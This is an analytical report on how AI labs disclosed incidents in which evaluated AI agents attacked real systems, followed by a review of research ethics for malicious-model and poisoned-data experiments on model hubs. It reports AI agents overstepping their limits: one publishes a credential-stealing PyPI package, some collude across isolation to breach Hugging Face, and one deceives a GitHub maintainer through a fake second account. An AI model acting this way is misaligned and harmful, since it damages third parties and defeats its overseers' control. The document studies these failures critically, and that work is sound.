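
### Malware that ran on fifteen systems

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a player breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model found a fictional company's instructions to install a Python package that did not exist, then published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI.

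Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems, including a database.

PyPI's automatic defences removed the package. Anthropic says it was online for roughly an hour. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, checked PyPI's public log and found that the registry had quarantined it within 18 minutes. Public statistics also showed 19 downloads that day through Python's standard installer. This can be consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems, because the model published three versions and one machine may have downloaded more than one.

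Hakan also estimated the harm a slower removal might have caused. The package was called mlflow-ui, and the genuine mlflow package had 778,243 downloads the same day. If one per cent of the people who downloaded it had installed mlflow-ui instead, the false package would have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. The one per cent is only an illustration, and nothing suggests that so many people would have confused the two names.

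This package ran almost the same number of times as the command in O'Reilly's ClawdHub test, but his command did no damage, whereas the package stole credentials that gave access to a company's database. Execution counts are therefore a poor way to compare the harm. Automated scanners also accounted for some of the fifteen executions, so the count does not measure how many programmers the package fooled.

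The exercise's designers had told a model skilled at hacking about a package whose name was unregistered on the real PyPI. They could easily have reduced the risk by registering the name themselves and uploading an empty package, as other researchers had done with missing packages.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The next day it identified the PyPI case and two others in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It began notifying the three affected organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one when it published its account on 30 July. Neither of the other two had noticed the break-in, and without Anthropic's message they might have gone on using passwords that someone else held.

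### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A group of OpenAI agents used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face in July. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

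The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face had detected it independently and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own (Willison 2026).

Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. The agents had also used other parties' exposed credentials, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

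Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May. According to Willison's timeline, based on the same talk, agents were leaving messages for one another within days of that date. He suggested that a company running thousands of training tasks at once could easily miss a few agents doing this. He thought this explained the lax monitoring but did not excuse it.

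### An agent that argued with a reviewer

The AISI case resembled the University of Minnesota's patches more than a package upload. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. SC Media reports that the agent wrongly concluded it could reach its target through a real developer's projects. It sent a malicious change to one of them, the open-source project myNetwork, on GitHub.

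Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent altered the code, claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. Constantin (2026) quotes one of the agent's replies in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*: "I don’t think your warning is fair". The agent also posed as another user of the project, using a second account to defend the first.

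Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent had meanwhile sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads.

AISI's security tools eventually detected data leaving the test environment. The institute stopped all its evaluations and contacted GitHub, Demir, the maintainer, Anthropic and OpenAI. It published a first account on 4 August without naming Demir or the project. Reuters later identified both in a report that included an interview with Demir.

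AISI found no evidence of real-world harm in its preliminary investigation. That seems right if harm means an infected computer or a stolen password, but Demir and the maintainer still lost time to a dispute with two fictitious people. The kernel reviewer who tried to teach someone posing as a beginner in 2020 had a similar complaint.

The institute then examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Most involved Mythos 5, but two involved an OpenAI model, so the problem was not limited to one developer's models. By searching the other runs, AISI gave the public a better idea of how often this happened than a report on myNetwork alone would have.

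### How long it took to tell people

The table lists the dates for the four cases. The artefact is the malicious dataset in the Hugging Face case and the change sent to myNetwork in the AISI case.

| Case | Agents' activity | Developer or tester found it | Affected party learned whose agents they were | First public account | Artefact identified publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 11 May | Unknown | Apparently not before September | RubyGems, 12 May; attribution to OpenAI, 11 September | RubyGems and outside analysts had the packages in May |
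| PyPI | 18 July | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Outsiders, by 17 September |
| Hugging Face | Until 13 July | By 21 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face's first account gave no name |
| AISI | 25–28 July | By 4 August | After AISI stopped its tests | AISI, 4 August | Later, through Reuters |

AISI published its account ten days after its first run and seven days after its last. The first large wave of uploads to RubyGems, by contrast, was not publicly attributed to OpenAI until 123 days later.

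A fairer comparison would start when each organisation learned what its agents had done. That date is unknown for RubyGems, so it is unclear whether OpenAI failed to check on its agents and learned of the uploads only in September, or knew in May and did not tell the registry's staff for four months.

Anthropic also took longer to disclose a fourth incident than the twelve days it took for the PyPI package. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access. It disclosed the incident in September, about eight months after it happened. That delay was longer than the one at RubyGems, though Anthropic reported the incident itself.

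After that discovery, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The short delays in the table cover only incidents that have been found, and the delay for any undiscovered incident is still growing. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) asked how many more incidents remained undiscovered.

### The companies' explanations

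OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) adds that this happened during a training run and that the tasks included collecting data and writing reports. It contrasts this explanation with the packages, some of which contained files named evil.rb and exploit.rb.

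A file's name is weak evidence of what an agent was trying to achieve, and the focus on council papers supports OpenAI's description of the tasks. But OpenAI's statement leaves out the attempt to steal API keys, which put people's keys at risk even if the assigned task was harmless.

The complaint that OpenAI stayed silent rests partly on second-hand evidence. The Nightingale Collective said it understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. OpenAI did not dispute this in its published reply. Willison thought OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face incident, or had found it and chosen not to contact RubyGems. He thought both possibilities were bad.

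The first possibility is more charitable but still hard to defend. By late July OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked one public service, and the RubyGems attack had been in the news since May. Hundreds of the packages carried a likely abbreviation of the company's name. Searching its records for contact with RubyGems would have been an obvious precaution.

Anthropic gave more detail but had to correct it. In July it called its incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, and they had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

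In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To test those beliefs, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

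The company now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, so its September account mostly adds to the July one rather than replacing it.

Anthropic partly blamed its early mistake on its wish to disclose quickly, which is a reason to keep the first notice to facts. In July, the security company needed to know which credentials the model had taken and when. Waiting six weeks to explain why the model had taken them would have harmed no one.

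### What defenders could not do without the missing details

Anthropic's July account described the PyPI package but did not name it. The company gave PyPI's staff the technical details they needed to recognise it. Others had to guess which package it was, so a business that had installed it on 18 July could not search its records for it. With the name, that search would have taken minutes.

In September Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties. It did not make clear whether these included the owners of all fifteen systems. PyPI lets people download packages without an account, so some owners may have been hard to identify. Publishing the package's name would have reached people whom neither Anthropic nor PyPI knew how to contact.

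Outsiders worked out the package's name anyway. A member known as Boyd, from an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, proposed mlflow-ui on 6 September and said he had written up the idea about a month earlier. Hakan checked the name against public records, using Anthropic's statements that the package was online only briefly and that few systems had downloaded it. Hakan's newsletter published the name on 17 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

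Withholding the package's name therefore gave little protection against anyone determined to find it, and it left ordinary users uninformed. A short delay may have been justified, because someone with the name might have found a surviving copy of the package and used it to locate the stolen credentials. Anthropic also wanted to protect the affected organisations, which is why it held back some transcripts. Both reasons would have been much weaker once the security company had replaced its credentials.

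RubyGems staff had the malicious packages but did not know who had made them or why. Socket considered several explanations, including spam, an experimental worm and "a deliberate test of package registry abuse". The last was a reasonable suspicion because researchers had been running unannounced experiments for years. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the maintainers first described the problem as a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic.

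OpenAI could have spared them much of this work by sending a message, and could have told them exactly which weaknesses the agents had tried to exploit. The agents tried to take users' API keys on 12 May, but RubyGems did not publish a security advisory about the flaw until 22 July, 71 days later. Criminals could have discovered it in the meantime. RubyGems might have found the flaw sooner by studying the packages it had, so OpenAI may not be responsible for the whole delay. Still, OpenAI had records of what its agents were trying to do, which RubyGems lacked.

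Investigators at Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters rejected the hostile code they needed to analyse, so they switched to an open model on their own machines. If OpenAI had identified itself earlier, it could have supplied its own logs of the attack.

AISI's decision not to name myNetwork hindered defenders much less than Anthropic's decision not to name the PyPI package, whose unknown downloaders needed the name to check their computers. The maintainer of myNetwork already knew about the malicious change and had rejected it, so there was no reason to think that the project's users had received it. Naming the project might also have drawn unwanted attention to the maintainer and Demir.

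### Does an accident carry the same duty?

Intent matters when assigning blame. O'Reilly decided to run a command on strangers' computers, while nobody at Anthropic decided to publish malware. But in both cases, the people affected need to know what ran on their systems, what it took and whether it can still do harm. Those responsible owe them that information even if the incident was an accident.

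A lab can have less excuse for staying silent about an accidental release than about a deliberate experiment, because there is no measurement for an early warning to spoil. Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it did not have that reason for leaving RubyGems uninformed.

The duty to warn can begin at different times in the two cases. O'Reilly knew about his skill from the moment he uploaded it, whereas Anthropic could not warn anybody about the PyPI package until it had found the transcript. The six days before then should not count as deliberate silence, but a developer should not be able to avoid the duty by never checking its records. Anyone who runs agents capable of attacking real systems therefore has to monitor them and report the findings.

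Requiring laboratories to notify affected parties could produce many trivial notices. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look, and almost all of them turned out not to contain a serious incident. A workable threshold would exclude ordinary page loads and cover cases in which an agent ran code on someone's system, used their credentials, published harmful material or tried to deceive a real person. Under that rule, Anthropic and AISI would each have had a few parties to contact.

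The AISI case also falls between an accident and a planned test. Its staff did not intend the attack on myNetwork, but they chose to let agents online with their security safeguards switched off. SC Media reports that the institute did not monitor every action live, and that some agents had received the prompt for a different exercise. Because AISI had accepted some risk on other people's behalf, it had a stronger obligation to watch the agents while they worked. It deserves credit for reporting the incident quickly, but a live monitor might have stopped the agent before it wrote to anyone.

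### Later promises

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced live monitoring and new rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organisations must isolate cyber tests by default, state which systems an agent may touch, and have a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond those systems. The rules should make incidents rarer and quicker to discover, but they set no deadline for an evaluator to contact an outsider whom an agent has harmed.

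In September Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. An outside investigator can check whether the company has missed incidents or explained them too generously, which is valuable because Anthropic's first search missed one case and its first explanation did not hold up on closer study.

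OpenAI's promises were mainly about security and investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had increased its monitoring, was slowing some research to improve security and would publish a full account of the attack. OpenAI did publish a technical report. After outsiders exposed the RubyGems incident in September, OpenAI said it would keep investigating as part of a broader review of its agents' activity. La Opinión reported that the company was reviewing the case with RubyGems.

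AISI said it would add live monitoring, search its other evaluations for incidents and reconsider giving agents full internet access. Anthropic went furthest on reporting, but the criteria it promised cover only what it publishes. A company whose credentials were stolen needs a private warning before publication, and a registry needs to know whose packages it is removing while the removal is under way.

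## Experiments run with permission, in private or behind gated access

Researchers can learn a good deal about a platform's defences without letting a stranger download anything harmful. Some have put their test files in private repositories, asked the platform for permission or worked on their own computers. Others have counted the malware already on the platform instead of planting their own.

### Testing Hugging Face's scanners

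Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, copied the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face to their own machines. The copies contained 22,834 saved model files, 59% of them in formats the team considered unsafe. The researchers inserted a payload that wrote "HACKED" to a text file, saved each altered model and loaded it again. This worked on 10,096 of the 10,528 files they tried. To have Hugging Face's scanner examine altered files, they used a private repository that only they could open.

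The 96% success rate shows only that someone who can alter such a file can add code to it, which follows largely from how the formats work. It does not show that an attacker had altered any of these models. The 1,901 successful attacks on files in ONNX, a format for moving models between different software, also required the victim to run the hidden instruction in a separate step.

Casey and colleagues also found that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of the 13,466 files in formats they called unsafe. These were public files as their owners had uploaded them, and the paper gives no separate result for the altered files in the private repository. The 38% figure also depends on which formats count as unsafe. Just over half of the unflagged files were in ONNX or NumPy formats, which *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classes as not vulnerable to code injection.

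A private repository suits this kind of test because the hub's software processes the file and nobody else can download it. The result applies to public uploads only if the hub scans both the same way.

Digregorio and colleagues asked Hugging Face for permission before uploading anything malicious. The company replied that, for security research, "we grant you permission to upload your models", and asked to hear about anything interesting. The team then uploaded attacks based on the six vulnerabilities it had found in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models, along with comparison files, some harmless and one malicious.

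| Files uploaded | Malicious? | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|
| First Keras attack | Yes | Unsafe |
| Second Keras attack | Yes | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras attack in an older file format | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two Skops attacks | Yes | Safe |
| Pickle file presented as a Skops file | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras model with a malicious custom function | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models with a harmless custom function | No | Unsafe |
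| Two Keras models with no custom function | No | Safe |

The harmless files showed that the scanners labelled custom functions "unsafe" even when the functions did nothing. Without these files, the same label on the Keras attacks would have looked like evidence that the scanners recognised malicious behaviour. The two Skops attacks got a "safe" label because none of the scanners supported that format, a specific fault that Hugging Face can correct.

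Asking permission seems to have had few drawbacks for the researchers. Warning a company's staff does not change how an automatic scanner works, although the company could adjust the scanner before a test. Earlier disclosure did affect one result. After the team's first Keras flaw became public, the security company Protect AI updated its detection rules, and its scanner was the only one to detect that attack. The researchers ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so it measured how well the scanners kept up with known threats, not new ones.

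A hub's operators cannot consent for the people who might download the files, so the safest version of this test would combine the two designs by using a private repository with the platform's agreement.

### Attacks on local copies

Leaderboards rank models by test scores or users' votes, and many people choose a model from near the top. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an attacker could get a poisoned model ranked that highly in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. They trained models on poisoned examples and, where a leaderboard's test questions were public, on those questions too. One text-search model put negative documents at the top of its results in 97.7% of the attack tests. Its score would have moved it from 57th place to 26th.

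The team never submitted the model. The test data was public, so it could calculate the model's score itself and compare it with the published ones. For leaderboards based on votes, it built small local simulations, including one with 13 language models. It then found that an attacker could almost always recognise the poisoned model's anonymous answers, which would let the attacker vote for them. O'Reilly, by contrast, had pushed his skill to the top of a real ranking.

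A calculated rank is almost as informative as a real one when the scoring rules are public, but it does not show whether the leaderboard's maintainers would have accepted the model or whether anyone would have downloaded it. A simulated vote also leaves out any checks a real site may run on voters.

Suri and colleagues used existing download figures to suggest how far a poisoned model might spread, so they didn't have to give one to anybody. In May 2025, one person's compressed version of Microsoft's Phi 3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads, almost as many as the 316,000 for Microsoft's own. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, but the comparison suggests that users readily accept modified models from individuals.

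HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes a test that began locally and then moved to a live service. The service converted PyTorch models into Safetensors, a format that stores weights without code. It had to load the original file first, so hostile code in that file could run. A bot then offered the converted model to the repository's owner. HiddenLayer's researchers first ran a local copy of the conversion program with a payload that printed "hi", and found that they could run code and bypass a check on the converted file's size.

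They then submitted a malicious model to Hugging Face's own converter and made the server contact an address they controlled. This showed that the live service could send data out, which they could not have learned from the local copy. An attacker could therefore steal the bot's access token and, posing as the bot, propose malicious changes to any repository. HiddenLayer says its researchers did not take the token.

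To test whether an attacker could also tamper with models that other people submitted later, they built a similar application on Hugging Face and tampered with that instead. Switching from the live service was sensible because this test could have damaged strangers' models.

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, but its article does not mention permission for the live test. If the researchers had sent Hugging Face the result of the local test, the company could have checked the server's network access itself. Only Hugging Face's records could show whether someone had already exploited the flaw. HiddenLayer raised that possibility because the bot had made more than 42,000 contributions.

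### Watching requests to lapsed domains

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. If a domain on the list lapses, a stranger can buy it and supply different images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) bought some lapsed domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without sending poisoned images. They estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for $60.

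The researchers could have worked out the price by checking which domains were for sale. The requests added evidence that people were still downloading from those addresses. They did not show whether anyone trained a model on the images or whether a user would have noticed that some had changed.

Each request reveals the IP address of someone who has not agreed to take part, as in O'Reilly's test. But buying the domains keeps attackers from getting them, just as registering an unclaimed package name does. Carlini and colleagues notified the datasets' maintainers and recommended defences, including publishing a hash for each image so that a user's software could reject any image that had changed.

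### Gated proofs of concept

A researcher who reports a flaw in a file format may need to give someone a working malicious file. The bug bounty platform huntr pays up to $1,500 for reports of flaws involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for those involving other formats, according to its page *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*. It aims to review each report within 45 days. The programme was still in beta, so huntr could not confirm when it would make the details of a flaw public.

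Researchers can deliver a proof-of-concept file through a gated repository on Hugging Face, which has a public page but opens its files only to approved accounts. One such repository, *Gated security PoC artifact*, contains a single ONNX proof of concept. According to its page, the flaw is under review, only the assigned reviewer will get access, and nobody else should request it. The explanation of the attack is in a private report to huntr.

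Gated access works only if the owner checks who is requesting it. Hugging Face also lets owners approve requests automatically, which would open the file to anyone who accepts the conditions. With manual approval, the only outsider exposed is a reviewer who knows what the file does and can open it on an isolated machine.

A gated file can prove that a technical flaw exists, but not whether ordinary users would spot it. Unlike an unlabelled sample, it has a public page that identifies it, so people who survey the hub for malware can leave it out of their count of attacks.

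### Counting malware that is already there

Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets on a mirror of Hugging Face run by the financial technology company Ant Group. They identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, or about one model in 7,800 and one dataset in 20,000. One script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

A researcher who uploads a malicious model learns that the hub accepts it, but not how many other people have uploaded one, so a planted artefact could not have produced those figures.

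The survey also gives some evidence of how long malicious files stay online. Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner for a little over three months in 2024, and the oldest malicious file they found dated from March 2022. So at least one had been online for about two years, four times as long as the reported poisoned dataset on Hugging Face.

The total alone does not show how long such files usually stay online. If people upload *a* malicious models a month and each stays online for an average of *D* months, a scan will find about *aD* of them. A total of 91 could come from 91 uploads a month that each stay online for one month, or from about four a month that each stay online for two years. Repeated scans could distinguish the two by recording when files appear and disappear. But researchers who find live malware should report it, so they cannot leave it online to see how long it stays up.

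Surveys also depend on how well scanners distinguish harmful code from unusual but harmless code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 still contained pickle-based models. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these model files "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them all and judged them harmless.

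Their own scanner did much better, wrongly flagging only 0.7% of the harmless files in a test collection. But even that error rate can produce mostly false alarms when malware is rare. If one model in 7,800 were malicious, a scanner that caught every malicious model and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones would find about 130 malicious models in a million and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in fifty would be real, so a survey's count is only as reliable as the manual review that follows the scan.

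Zhao and colleagues reviewed their findings by hand and concluded that some of the flagged code came from researchers' proofs of concept and posed no direct harm. The breakdown of malicious behaviour still includes this code, so not all 91 models were attacks.

The researchers also used GitHub to publish the malicious files they had found. This helps people who build scanners, but the copies will remain even if Hugging Face deletes the originals. A gated repository could have served the same people with less risk to everyone else.

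### Research samples mistaken for attacks

In 2024 the security company JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face now uses, reported about 100 malicious models on the hub. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* states that the count includes only models with real, harmful payloads, but it describes most of the "malicious" payloads as attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog later told the news site Ars Technica that ten of the models were truly malicious.

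Even some of the worst examples may have come from researchers. One model connected the user's computer to a server and gave whoever ran the server full control of the computer. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. Another account later uploaded a model with almost the same code. That model's page had a warning not to download it.

JFrog set up a decoy computer, filled it with fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server. No commands arrived before the connection ended a day later. This is consistent with the uploader only experimenting, though a criminal might also have recognised the decoy or had no interest in it. Either way, anyone who loaded the model gave a stranger access to their computer.

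Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after several user reports that it was dangerous. JFrog considered these users victims, although they may have inspected the file without running it. As with PoisonGPT, a programmer who loaded the sister model by name would have missed the warning on its page, but a gate would have stopped the download.

These samples also distort research. Zhao and colleagues attribute ten malicious models to that second account, and nine of the 14 malicious files that Casey and colleagues found contain almost the same code that JFrog published. The three studies probably counted some of the same uploads, so adding their totals would exaggerate the threat.

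JFrog uploaded a test model, which passed Hugging Face's scan without a warning. Testing in a private repository would probably have revealed the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues used a model from the same account as their example of potentially malicious code. Qin and colleagues' 2026 paper uses an example of a malicious model with "bsidesSF" in its name, apparently after a security conference in San Francisco. That model may also have begun as a demonstration. Labelling test models clearly would prevent some of this confusion, and deleting them afterwards would prevent more.

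### What Hugging Face and GitHub allow

Hugging Face's content policy restricts code designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to a computer. The company gave Digregorio and colleagues permission, which shows that it will make exceptions for researchers who ask. It has also enforced the rule less strictly than the wording suggests. When JFrog ran its scan, Hugging Face marked dangerous pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them.

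GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* give researchers general permission to post material for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, including "dual-use" material that could help both attackers and defenders. They forbid using GitHub to support an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for instance by delivering malicious programs to victims. If attackers widely abuse a piece of research, GitHub may put it behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it.

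GitHub's exception fits labelled samples, which people open to study malware, much better than planted artefacts, which have to pass for something useful. The reported Hugging Face dataset, for example, was advertised as filtered for quality, so its users had no reason to think they were handling an exploit.

A model hub also has a practical reason to be stricter than GitHub. Programs routinely fetch models by name and load them at once, whereas a visitor to a GitHub repository of malware samples usually has to choose a file and run it deliberately. This is a difference of degree, because programs can also install code directly from GitHub.

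### Legal protection for good-faith research

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately by sending it code. Under a Department of Justice policy of May 2022, federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The findings must also be used mainly to make such systems or their users safer.

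The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still bring charges under its own laws, and a platform or an injured user can still sue. Permission from the platform is therefore better protection than the policy, though it covers only the platform's own systems.

The designs in this section carry very different legal risks. A researcher who attacks a copy on their own computer has not accessed anyone else's machine. HiddenLayer's live test fits the policy's definition reasonably well, because the researchers were investigating an existing flaw and say they stopped once they confirmed it. Distributing a model that runs hidden code on strangers' computers is harder to defend as a method designed to avoid harm. An inert payload like O'Reilly's helps, but it still runs without the user's informed consent.

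The law on unauthorised access may not apply to a poisoned dataset until someone exploits a program that contains the backdoor, because downloading the dataset does not give the researcher access to the user's computer. The researcher could still face a claim for the cost of retraining a model, or penalties from the platform.

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 distinguishes more directly between finding a danger and creating one. It exempts researchers from punishment for some acts that would otherwise be cybercrimes, but only if they look for vulnerabilities they did not create, promptly report what they find, and avoid methods such as phishing and installing malware. A researcher could argue that the flaw under study was the hub's weak scanning, which already existed, but planting a model that installs malware would still break the condition on methods.

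### The missing evidence about users

Scanner tests cannot show whether people notice and report a harmful upload. Digregorio and colleagues came closer by surveying 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models. They did not tell participants that the study was about security, because knowing this might have made participants worry about it. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when a piece of Keras code had its "safe mode" switched on.

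Those answers suggest that safety labels make people less wary, which is troubling given that Hugging Face labelled two malicious files "safe". However, the survey was small and only measured what people said. How comfortable or worried they reported feeling may not predict whether they would read a file before running it.

To study people's behaviour with their consent, researchers could recruit programmers to choose and use models from a private imitation of a hub, include one model with an inert payload, and explain everything afterwards. Participants might be more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study, or less careful because the computer was not their own. The researchers could learn which warning signs people notice, but not how often a busy programmer stops to report one.

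Hubs already hold better evidence about reporting. For each malicious upload it removes, Hugging Face could publish the upload date, the date of the first complaint, the number of downloads in between, and whether a user or a scanner found the file. The complaints about the model in JFrog's article show that some users report dangerous files, but JFrog does not say how many people had downloaded the model before those complaints. Even a complete record of removals would omit malicious uploads nobody has noticed.

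## Applying disclosure deadlines to poisoned data and models

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws give developers time to write a fix and users time to install it. A gap in how a hub checks uploads may need that time, but the hub can remove a poisoned dataset immediately.

### Current deadlines

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days a tough enough deadline for a large organisation. It also rejects open-ended secrecy, because people often feel they must publish to force a repair when no one acts on their reports.

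The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. In November 2026 it began publishing details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

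AI companies now report flaws that their models find in other people's software, and they have set their own terms for disclosure. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's disclosure deadlines will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the timing open by default, but the company kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest.

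For research on language models, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. None of the 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences that it examined reported doing this. Some researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it, and others had attacked models they had trained themselves, so there was nobody to contact. But 41 of the papers did not discuss ethics at all.

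### What the waiting period is for

Project Zero's previous rule separated the time needed to write a fix from the time needed to install it. A vendor had 90 days to issue a patch, and if it met that deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch issued on day 47 and details published on day 77.

The extra month was for users to install the patch. Willis (2025), writing for the team, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for a user only when the update is on that user's device. Before then, a phone maker may take months to pass on a chip maker's fix.

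Project Zero dropped the month-long delay because attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that withholding the details once a patch is out gives users a false sense of secrecy. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* supports her argument with two experiences of the security researcher Himanshu Anand. With a language model's help, he turned a patch for the web framework React into a working attack in half an hour. When he reported a different flaw, in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Two anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they show why a long embargo protects users less than it once did.

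Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could make them prioritize the team's reports over more serious ones. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up".

Removing a planted artefact requires no patch, so this trade-off does not arise. Leaving it up longer gives the researcher more evidence but does not benefit users.

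The 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend cannot serve as a rule for planted artefacts, because their advice covers when a paper may appear, not how long a harmful file may stay online. A researcher could tell a hub about a poisoned dataset 60 days before publication, leave it online for all 60 days and still follow the advice.

### Who the vendor is

A software vendor usually wrote the product, distributes it and can change it. With a poisoned dataset, these roles belong to different parties. The researcher published the dataset and already knows what is wrong with it. The hub can remove it, and the company that supplies the hub's scanner may have to update the scanner's rules. Anyone who trained a model on the data has to repair that model, and the researcher probably doesn't know who they are.

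CERT/CC's practice suits poisoned data and models better than the word "vendor" suggests, because the centre shares a report before publication with anyone it trusts who can help solve the problem, including companies whose own products are unaffected.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) did something similar with malicious models they had found. They built ModelShield, a program that runs a model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. Of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, it identified 41 as malicious. One connected the user's computer to a server on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that could take control of the computer.

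Ali and Case reported the model to Hugging Face, which removed it within two days, and the server to AWS, which took action against it. Removing the model stopped new downloads, but copies already on people's machines would still try to reach the server. AWS could cut those copies off from their controller by shutting the server down, so it was best placed to protect people who already had the file, even though it had no part in distributing it.

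The account that uploaded this model had "TestingSpace" in its name, so the model may have been another research sample, though Ali and Case counted it as real malware.

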